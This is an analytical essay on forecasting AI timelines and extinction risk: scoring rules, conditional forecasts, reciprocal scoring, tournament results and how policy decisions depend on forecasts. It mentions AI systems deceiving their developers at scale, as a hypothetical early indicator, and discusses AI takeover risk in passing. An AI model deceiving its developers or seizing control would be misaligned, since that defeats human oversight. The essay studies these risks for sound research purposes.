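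When a quantity is not elicitable, it can sometimes be calculated from other quantities that are. Like the mode, the variance is not elicitable, but a forecaster can be rewarded for giving the mean and the average of the squared values, which are enough to calculate it. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) proved in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that no finite list of such quantities is enough to calculate the mode, even if every distribution is a mixture of bell curves. Their proof covers only quantities that meet a fairly mild technical condition.

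Forecasters can name the most likely interval of a fixed length, such as the twelve months with the highest probability. Naming that interval is the best strategy if they are penalized 1 point when the event falls outside the interval they name. A shorter interval has a midpoint closer to the mode, but estimating it requires more outcomes. Dearborn and Frongillo describe a simulation by Heinrich in which the distribution had two peaks, one slightly higher than the other. He ran 1,000 trials for each of six interval lengths. For every length, the estimated midpoint was closer to the higher peak in at most 438 trials, and shortening the intervals further made the results worse.

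An AI forecast has one outcome, so these difficulties are partly theoretical. But they mean that nobody could build up a good record of scoring "most likely dates" as such. Organisers have to fix the length of the interval first, and that length can change which date counts as most likely, as the earlier example with two-year blocks showed.

Dimitriadis and colleagues developed a test for mode forecasts to examine what survey respondents report. For a mean forecast, errors should average zero and nothing the forecaster knew should predict them. For a median forecast, outcomes should land above and below equally often. The mode has no exact equivalent, so their test gives most weight to outcomes close to the forecast and checks whether those above it balance those below. The range that counts as close narrows as the sample grows. The test is approximate and becomes exact only with unlimited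 data, but it performed well in their simulations even with small samples.

### What do people report when asked for one number?

Laboratory experiments mostly support the earlier finding that people predicting their own earnings give something close to a mode. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which participants chose the mode more often than any other summary, and a 1964 experiment in which people with the right incentives could predict the mode and the median accurately but struggled with the mean.

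The economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) checked more directly, by comparing each forecaster's single prediction with the same person's probabilities. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks US forecasters for a single prediction of growth and inflation and for the probabilities they give to a series of ranges. These probabilities limit where each forecaster's mean, median and mode can be. Most of the single predictions were consistent with those limits, whichever of the three measures the economists used. Those that weren't tended to be more favorable, with higher growth or lower inflation than the forecaster's own probabilities implied.

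This is reassuring for economic forecasts about the next year or so, where the three summaries are often close together, but much less reassuring for forecasts of AI dates. The more optimistic answers also show that a forecaster's single number can be biased even when the forecaster has already written down a better one.

### Who gets paid if nobody survives?

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If someone forecasts when AI will arrive given no catastrophe, and a catastrophe happens, the forecast is void and counts as neither right nor wrong.

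For extinction, every forecast is void in this way, whether or not it has a condition attached. Suppose a tournament pays by a proper scoring rule, and the forecaster cares only about payments she is alive to receive. Let *S* be survival and *X* any event she has to forecast. If she reports *q*, her expected score is

P(*S*) × [P(*X* given *S*) × (score for *q* if *X* happens) + P(not *X* given *S*) × (score for *q* if it doesn't)].

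Her report doesn't affect P(*S*), so she only needs to make the part in square brackets as good as possible. That part is the expected score of someone who believes *X* has probability P(*X* given *S*). Since the rule is proper, her best report is P(*X* given *S*).

For example, suppose she gives a 20% chance to a war over AI by 2050, and thinks that half of such wars would cause extinction and that nothing else would. By her estimate, people survive in 90% of futures, including 10% that have a war, so her best report is 10/90, or about 11%, instead of 20%. For the same reason, the forecaster who thought early and late AI equally likely would report 40% for early AI.

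If *X* is extinction, P(*X* given *S*) is zero, so a forecaster gets the best score by reporting zero, however worried she is. Bets have the same problem if both sides pay only at the end, because a pessimist who bet on extinction could never collect.

A pessimist could borrow money now and repay it only if humanity survives. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would break even by borrowing $100 and promising to repay $111, before interest. Over 25 years, interest matters far more than a small risk. At 3% a year, an ordinary $100 loan grows to $209. A 1% chance of extinction raises the break-even repayment to about $211, but so would an interest rate of 3.04% with no extinction risk. Anyone estimating extinction risk from such loans would need to know the fair interest rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

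Scoring a conditional forecast can be hard even when breaking the condition would not be catastrophic. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 would be void if there were a "substantial" deliberate slowdown, but people can judge that fairly only if someone wrote down what counts as substantial before the result was known.

If the catastrophe happens, nobody can score a catastrophe-removed forecast, because no record of outcomes could settle a disagreement like the one between Ann, Ben and Cara.

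Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe a related problem. Suppose forecasters estimate how many people will die of COVID-19 if a government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. A government is more likely to require masks when deaths are rising, so a forecaster may correctly predict more deaths with a requirement than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives. A proper scoring rule would reward that answer. To find out how masks affect deaths, the organisers must ask about a requirement imposed immediately with everything else unchanged, but then they can never observe what would have happened without it.

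### Would questions about smaller catastrophes help?

One approach is to ask about disasters that most people would survive, so that forecasters would likely still be alive to be scored. Metaculus, a forecasting website, did this in its Ragnarök series. It asked whether the world's population would fall by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100 and, if so, what the cause would be and whether the loss would reach 95%.

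The first threshold nearly removes the incentive to lie. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and thinks she is as likely to survive as anyone else. She has a 99% chance of being alive afterward, and a 9% chance that the disaster happens and she survives it, so her best report is 9/99, or about 9.1%.

The second threshold brings the incentive back. If she gives a 2% chance to a disaster that kills 95% of people, she would have only a 5% chance of surviving it, so her best report falls to 0.1%.

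Questions about smaller disasters are therefore safer to score but less useful, because someone still has to estimate how often a disaster that kills 10% of humanity would go on to kill everyone. That estimate varies greatly by cause. In a large 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was more than fifty times their median chance of nuclear extinction. For AI, the ratio was less than six. A forecaster with an excellent record on smaller disasters could still be wrong about how often they lead to extinction.

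### Can forecasters score each other?

Under *reciprocal scoring*, the organisers divide accurate forecasters into two independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. People who come closest win the most money. The organisers can pay them within days, without waiting for the outcome, so the forecasters' chance of surviving a catastrophe no longer affects their best answer.

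Karger and colleagues use an example to explain why predicting other people's answers should lead to the truth. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or work hard and arrive at 500 million. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer.

If all three said zero, none of them would gain by changing their answer, because a different answer would lose the prize. The same is true of 100 million. To rule out answers that take no work, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same number. Then 500 million is the only answer that nobody would want to change. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea as a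 *Schelling point*, an answer people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters may still have reasons to hide what they believe. A forecaster who believes extinction has a 10% chance, but expects the other group to say 1%, will expect to score best by answering 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that in a group of people with strong records, nobody has much reason to expect the others to be biased. A forecaster might also ignore something only she knows, because she expects the other group to miss it. To address this, Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%.

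In the paper's first experiment, people randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people scored on real outcomes with a proper scoring rule. Both groups were more accurate than a control group scored by neither method. In a second study, highly accurate forecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 US policies by how many COVID-19 deaths they would prevent, and according to the paper, the ranking held up well in hindsight.

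The experiment is good evidence that the method makes people work harder and answer sensibly. It can't show that the method is accurate for extinction, because it could only use questions whose answers became known. The assumption that careful people will converge is also weakest for extinction. If experts with good records share a blind spot about AI, each will correctly predict the others' answers, and all will be paid even though the answers are wrong.

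In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call reciprocal scoring a silver standard and real outcomes the gold standard. They recommend reciprocal scoring where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or helps predict real outcomes. They also suggest attaching a reciprocal question to every long-range question, so that forecasters get some feedback before the outcome is known.

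### What can early indicators tell us?

Forecasters can also be scored on events in the next few years that bear on the distant outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want clusters of such indicators, each strongly related to the outcome but not to the others, so that they don't all repeat the same information.

How much an indicator matters depends on how much more likely it is in futures with a catastrophe than in futures without one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe. She thinks there is a 60% chance that AI systems will deceive their developers on a large scale by 2030 in the futures with a catastrophe, and a 30% chance in the others. If this deception occurs, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises to 18% (0.06 out of 0.33). If it doesn't, her estimate falls to 6%. An indicator that is equally likely in both cases would leave her estimate at 10%, even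 if it were dramatic.

Good indicators are hard to find. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), structured interviews with 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters produced 75 candidate questions. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

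Even with a perfect indicator, outcomes in 2030 can show whether she was right about the deceptive systems, but not whether her 60% and 30% were right. Those numbers describe how the present is connected to a catastrophe that either hasn't happened or has left nobody to check them.

### What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ask?

The Forecasting Research Institute tried several of these methods together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, explained their reasons in writing and revised their numbers. Participants could win prizes for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

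A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The first two rows of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the rest come from the account of the AI results that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. Each figure is a group's median estimate of the chance that the event happens by 2100.

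| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups had months to persuade each other, but neither materially changed the other's views. Their forecasts of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of eight, even though the forecasters were careful and had strong incentives. This is a problem for a method that assumes hard work leads everyone to the same answer.

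Part of the gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting on effective altruism, a movement unusually concerned about such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the institute's announcement also point out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The answer format may matter too. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of about a million. Nobody has shown how much of that effect carries over to experts, though an institute staff member expected it to be smaller for them.

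For dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Only their predictions of others' forecasts earned a reciprocal score. A participant who thought the probability was 10% and expected others to say 1% could report both numbers, so this version removed the reason to hide a belief. But it did not directly reward participants for forming their own forecasts carefully.

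The forecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower risks of extinction from AI. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among experts in the top fifth it was 0.24%. This favours the lower numbers if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. However, the top fifth of experts contained only five people, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so they may just know each other's views.

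Adding a condition also changed the forecasts. After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. The median was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Without that condition, the same people had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225% and 2%, respectively. The superforecasters therefore seem to be calm about AI largely because they doubt that AGI will arrive by 2070. The comparison is rough because the later question covered extinction from any cause.

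The choice of scoring rule matters more than usual for risks this small, because a quadratic rule gives people almost no reason to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. If someone believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1%, she adds 0.00008 to her expected penalty under a quadratic rule, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, and 0.014 under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic increase is still about 65 times as large when each increase is divided by the penalty its rule gives for answering 50%.

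### How accurate were the forecasts by 2025 and 2026?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
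| Score reached on MMLU, a broad exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we multiply the probabilities in each column, as the logarithmic score in effect does, the four results together are about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence for the experts if the questions were independent, but a single surprise, faster progress in language models, probably explains most of each result.

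Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.60 million among the experts and 0.32 million among the superforecasters.

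Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. The institute adds that many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which favors simple rules.

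For forecasts of extinction, the most important result is that participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. Their records therefore give little reason to prefer 1% to 6%. The records are also short, since according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

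Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own forecasts and those of the institute's newer panel of AI experts and superforecasters, which answered more recent questions, with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters had again underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year, which it did in April.

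Todd was on the panel and chose which forecasts to discuss, so his assessment is less systematic than the institute's report. He also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve were not necessarily wrong about its consequences, and a forecast of extinction depends on both.

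The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

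## Which kind of forecast does a decision need?

An accurate forecast does little to help someone choose between options if it leaves out the part of the distribution that the choice depends on. One way to compare options is by expected value, the probability-weighted average used earlier to define existential catastrophe. Calculating it generally requires the whole distribution, because an option can do well in some futures and badly in others.

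Suppose a workshop does by hand what the machine in the first worked example will do automatically. The owner could spend $180,000 on a tool that would add $100,000 to her profits in each full year before the year the machine goes on sale, for up to five years. If she plans for the most likely year, year 2, she expects one year of extra profit and a net loss of $80,000, so she doesn't buy the tool.

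Over the whole distribution, the expected number of years of extra profit is

0.1 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.5.

Buying the tool therefore gains her $70,000 on average, so planning for the mode leads her to the worse choice. Planning for the median, year 3, leads her to the right choice at this price. But if the tool cost $220,000, planning for the median would also lead her to turn it down, even though buying it would gain her $30,000 on average.

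### When is one number enough?

The owner could have decided from a single number, 2.5 years, if someone had given it to her, but that number applies only to this tool. For a tool that lasted ten years, she would need to know how late the late arrivals are. A forecaster who doesn't know what readers have to decide can't work out the right number for them.

The mean is enough if the value of an option rises in proportion to the quantity being forecast, or if the cost of an error grows with its square. With dates, though, being early and being late often have different costs. Suppose a government wants to be ready for a new technology. Each year of being ready too early costs *a*, and each year of being unprepared after the technology arrives costs *b*. Planning to be ready slightly later saves money if the technology arrives after the planned date and loses money if it arrives before. At the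 best date the two effects balance, so

P(arrival before the best date) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the government should be ready for transformative AI by the date at which there is a 10% chance that it has arrived. In Ord's forecast, that date is about 2029, although his median is 2038. The median would be the right date only if being early and being late were equally bad.

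### Planning for early and late arrival

Some plans depend mainly on the chance that transformative AI arrives by a particular date. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an impact, including the time to find a publisher and readers. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within that time and makes the book too late at one in five. The book's expected value is therefore 80% of what it would be if it were certain to be in time. For someone who put the chance at 60%, that figure would be only 40%, so the book would have to be 2.5 times as good as a project with an immediate impact to be equally worthwhile.

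Ord argues in *Broad timelines* that people should plan for the whole range of possible AI timelines. Founding an organisation, starting a research field and training students all take years to pay off. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be their best option about half the time once they take AI into account. He suspects that people who specialise in AI risk do too little of this slow work.

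Ord thinks governments and universities make the opposite mistake. He wants them to *hedge* against early arrival by giving it more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. An official who hears that experts disagree may be tempted to believe whichever date is convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until the AI arrives.

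Early and late arrival of transformative AI also call for different plans. If it comes in 2028, the main companies and the US president will probably be the same as now. By 2035, today's leading AI companies may have collapsed, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may support regulation that no legislature would pass today. Plans that depend on today's politicians would then be much less useful, and some plans that look hopeless now could work.

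### Should early dates get more effort than their probability?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of this in a comment on Ord's essay, but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He argued mainly that work for early arrival has more *leverage*, meaning that it does more good if the future it is meant for comes about, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. He also thought that such work usually stays useful if AI comes later, whereas work for late arrival helps less if AI comes soon.

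The table compares two projects, using made-up values for the good each would do.

| Project | Value if AI comes within five years | Value if AI comes later | Expected value with a 50% chance of early AI | Expected value with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For early arrival | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| For late arrival | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The project for early arrival has the higher expected value whenever the chance of early AI is above about 29%. At 30%, it is the better choice even though late arrival is more than twice as likely.

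A whole community also has to account for diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of effort on a scenario adds as much value as the previous doubling, work on early arrival doesn't help with late arrival or vice versa, and work on early arrival has three times the leverage. The best share of effort for each scenario is then proportional to its probability times its leverage. If early arrival has a 20% chance, this product is 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 for late arrival, so early arrival should get 43% of the effort. If early arrival has a 50% chance, it should get 75%.

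Ord and Greenblatt therefore disagree less than it seems. Both have wide distributions, and both would put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone warrants. They disagree about how likely early arrival is (though they forecast different milestones), how much leverage it brings, and whether the people already working on AI risk neglect slow projects. A community that put three quarters of its effort into early arrival could follow Greenblatt's advice and still fund some of the books and organisations Ord wants.

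But leverage may not be highest for the earliest dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, points out that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is better. Forethought's two estimators put the value of a future without a takeover 30–50% higher if full automation of AI research comes in 2035 instead of 2027. Their main reason is that a small group is more likely to seize power if AI arrives early. They put the value 55–90% higher for 2035 than for 2045, when they expect authoritarian countries to have more influence.

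On these figures, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may achieve the larger cut in the 2027 case, but that funders should concentrate on dates nearer 2035. The estimators call many of their inputs guesses and say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day. The note supports the claim that leverage depends on the type of work more strongly than the claim that 2035 is the best date to plan for.

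### Are the probabilities reliable enough?

All these calculations need probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments have no usable ones for human extinction from AI. They say a forecaster could not justify such a number to a sceptic by counting past cases, as a car insurer counts accidents, because nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 75th percentile of the AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the 25th percentile of the superforecasters'.

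They also argue that past accuracy can't show whom to trust, because it barely reveals whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does too, except that it gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score.

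That number is so large partly because they give the two forecasters different questions, so luck affects the scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerns an event with less than a 1% chance. Scores could therefore show that someone exaggerates ordinary rare risks. But nobody can ask a thousand questions about extinction, and skill at forecasting ordinary risks might not carry over to it.

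Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction to restrict what people do, for example by banning open releases of AI models. They argue that in a democracy, the people a restriction burdens deserve a justification they could reasonably accept. They also warn that when billions of lives are at stake, an expected-value calculation can favor drastic measures even if the estimated risk is only 1% and poorly supported. They don't object to companies using such forecasts, or to forecasts of AI milestones.

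In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, replies that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, but in vague words such as "negligible". She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The error still supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only that the risk was negligible and would become worrying after an attack.

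Hickman also cites Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This is weaker support, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting methods work for geopolitics. A more telling objection came from a reader of their essay, who argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely.

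How reliable a probability needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a $1 billion measure would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The measure is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. Two forecasters who put the chance at 2% and 12% would both approve it, so the government doesn't need to know which of them is right. But if the measure cost $50 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and only the second forecaster would approve it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* relies on a low threshold, as in the first case, when it argues that even a 1% chance that people will develop, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions.

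### Policies that work in several futures

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They recommend early-warning systems, AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also recommend, more cautiously, policies such as encouraging open releases of AI models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Those policies fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test, and favouring them requires judging that superintelligence is unlikely, even if nobody puts a number on it. Hickman similarly asks what range of risk the pair's policies are supposed to cover.

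They returned to the subject in an essay that the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) introduces. Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with the essay, quotes its three objections to extraordinary interventions. Such interventions tend to restrict people because of harms that have not yet happened, limit the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. Better forecasts would do little to answer the last two objections.

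People who take transformative AI more seriously also propose policies that don't need a precise probability. *Radical Optionality* assumes only a "real possibility" that such AI will arrive within ten years. It argues that governments cannot wait until the AI arrives, because they will need years to build the institutions to govern it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests prioritizing preparations that would be valuable in many futures, or that cheaply protect against the most severe ones.

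Decision theorists have formal rules for choosing without probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, describes two. The *max-min* rule picks the option whose worst result is best, and the review describes it as often too conservative. The *min-max regret* rule uses each option's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best choice in a given possible world, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

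| Policy | Value if AI is fairly safe | Value if AI is dangerous | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Prepare | 90 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Halt development | 55 | 60 | 55 | 45 |

A government using max-min would halt development, while one using min-max regret would prepare. A government using expected value would halt development only if the chance of dangerous AI were above 78%, and would prepare if it were between 17% and 78%. A government can avoid stating a probability, but its choice will still make sense only for some probabilities. It also has to decide which worlds to include in the table.

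A robust policy can be an aggressive one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 models of the climate and economy from published research and finds the best policy for each. It then tests the 100 policies across the models by min-max regret, and finds that the robust choice is to cut emissions faster.

### When the decision affects survival

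Someone who uses a forecast conditional on no catastrophe must also ask whether the decision changes the chance of catastrophe. For any action,

expected value = P(survival given the action) × value if we survive + P(catastrophe given the action) × value if we do not.

A forecast conditioned on no catastrophe helps estimate only how good each option would be if we survive. That is enough to rank the options only when they all leave us the same chance of survival and would all be equally good or bad if a catastrophe occurred. The chance of survival then scales every difference between the options equally, so it cannot change which one is best.

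Deciding how to invest a pension is such a case. Buying shares instead of bonds doesn't affect humanity's survival, and if everyone dies before the saver retires, both are worth nothing. So she can safely compare them using only the futures in which she retires.

Deciding how much to save is different, because a catastrophe would wipe out her savings but not the enjoyment she had already had from spending. Suppose $1,000 saved would be worth 1.5 times as much to her in retirement as $1,000 spent now, if no catastrophe occurs. A 10% chance of catastrophe before then lowers that to 1.35 times, so she should still save. Spending would be better only if the chance were above one in three. If she thinks the risk is small, a forecast that assumes no catastrophe is good enough for this decision.

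Ignoring catastrophe can lead to the wrong choice of safety policy, even when the risk is modest. Suppose a government can let AI develop quickly, with an 80% chance that people survive and a future worth 100 if they do. Or it can slow AI down, with a 90% chance of survival and a future worth 95. Among only the futures in which people survive, the fast policy looks better, by 100 to 95, because this comparison leaves out the slow policy's higher chance of survival. Over all futures, with catastrophe valued at zero, the slow policy is better, by 85.5 to 80.

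Giving every catastrophe a value of zero is also an assumption. Existential catastrophes include permanent dictatorships, some of which could be worse than extinction. If one policy risks extinction and another risks such a dictatorship, the government has to value the two outcomes separately.

### Planning around a comfortable assumption

People also make conditional plans because the alternative looks hopeless. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, warned against this in a post on April Fools' Day 2022, though he had said much the same on other days. He describes people who notice a possibility that would ruin their plan, decide they are doomed anyway if it is true, and so assume it is false. Then they do the same with the next such possibility. If a plan rests on five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, it fits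 only 0.24% of futures. Yudkowsky says an expected-value argument could justify at most one such assumption, and that people who make these assumptions usually don't keep count of them.

These plans can also do harm if their assumptions are false. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of survival, and a plan relies on an assumption that has a 2% chance of being true. The plan would raise the chance of survival to 50% if the assumption is true, but cut it to 5% if it is false. The plan looks excellent to anyone who makes the assumption, but it lowers the overall chance of survival to 5.9%. Greenblatt's case for focusing on early AI avoids this mistake as long as he multiplies the leverage by the probability that AI arrives early and counts what the work would do if AI came late.

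*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, recommends thinking like a losing card player who plans around the few cards that could still win the game (her "outs"). It accepts his warning but distinguishes comfortable assumptions from things that must go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires both a technical solution and an international agreement, someone can sensibly work on the agreement even though the technical solution is unlikely. Commenters objected that a card player can work out which cards would save her, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so a desperate plan could ruin a chance that its author never noticed.

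### Warnings that people act on

Publishing a forecast of a disaster can make the disaster less likely. Suppose a town has a 60% chance of a flood if nobody acts, but people take more precautions when the published forecast is higher, so a forecast of *q* lowers the chance to 60% − *q*/2. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the chance falls to 30%. If she publishes 30%, it falls only to 45%. Only a forecast of 40% is still correct after she publishes it.

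A commenter on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that such a *fixed point* always exists if the chance changes continuously with the forecast. It may not exist if people respond all at once. Suppose the town builds a dike only if the forecast is at least 20%, and the dike cuts the chance of a flood from 60% to 5%. Any forecast below 20% leaves the chance at 60%, and any forecast of 20% or more reduces it to 5%, so every forecast she could publish would be wrong.

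To judge whether more precautions are worthwhile, the town needs the chance of a flood with them and without them, which a forecast of 40% does not provide even if it is correct. The essay therefore recommends conditional forecasts, such as a 60% chance if nobody acts and a 5% chance with a dike. If the town builds the dike and stays dry, that does not make the 60% warning wrong, but nobody can score it either. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is also a conditional warning, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. According to the essay, some of the disagreement about AI risk probably comes from unstated assumptions about how governments and companies will respond.

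Leaving out the condition can also make people complacent. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagines a large asteroid on course for Earth, which governments would probably try to deflect. If they were certain to succeed, the overall chance of extinction would be close to zero, but anyone who took that as a reason not to prepare would make extinction more likely. The commenter doubts that forecasters can define "if nobody acts" for AI, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. But forecasters can use current law as the baseline instead, and compare the risk under it with the risk under a specific proposal, such as licences for the most powerful systems.
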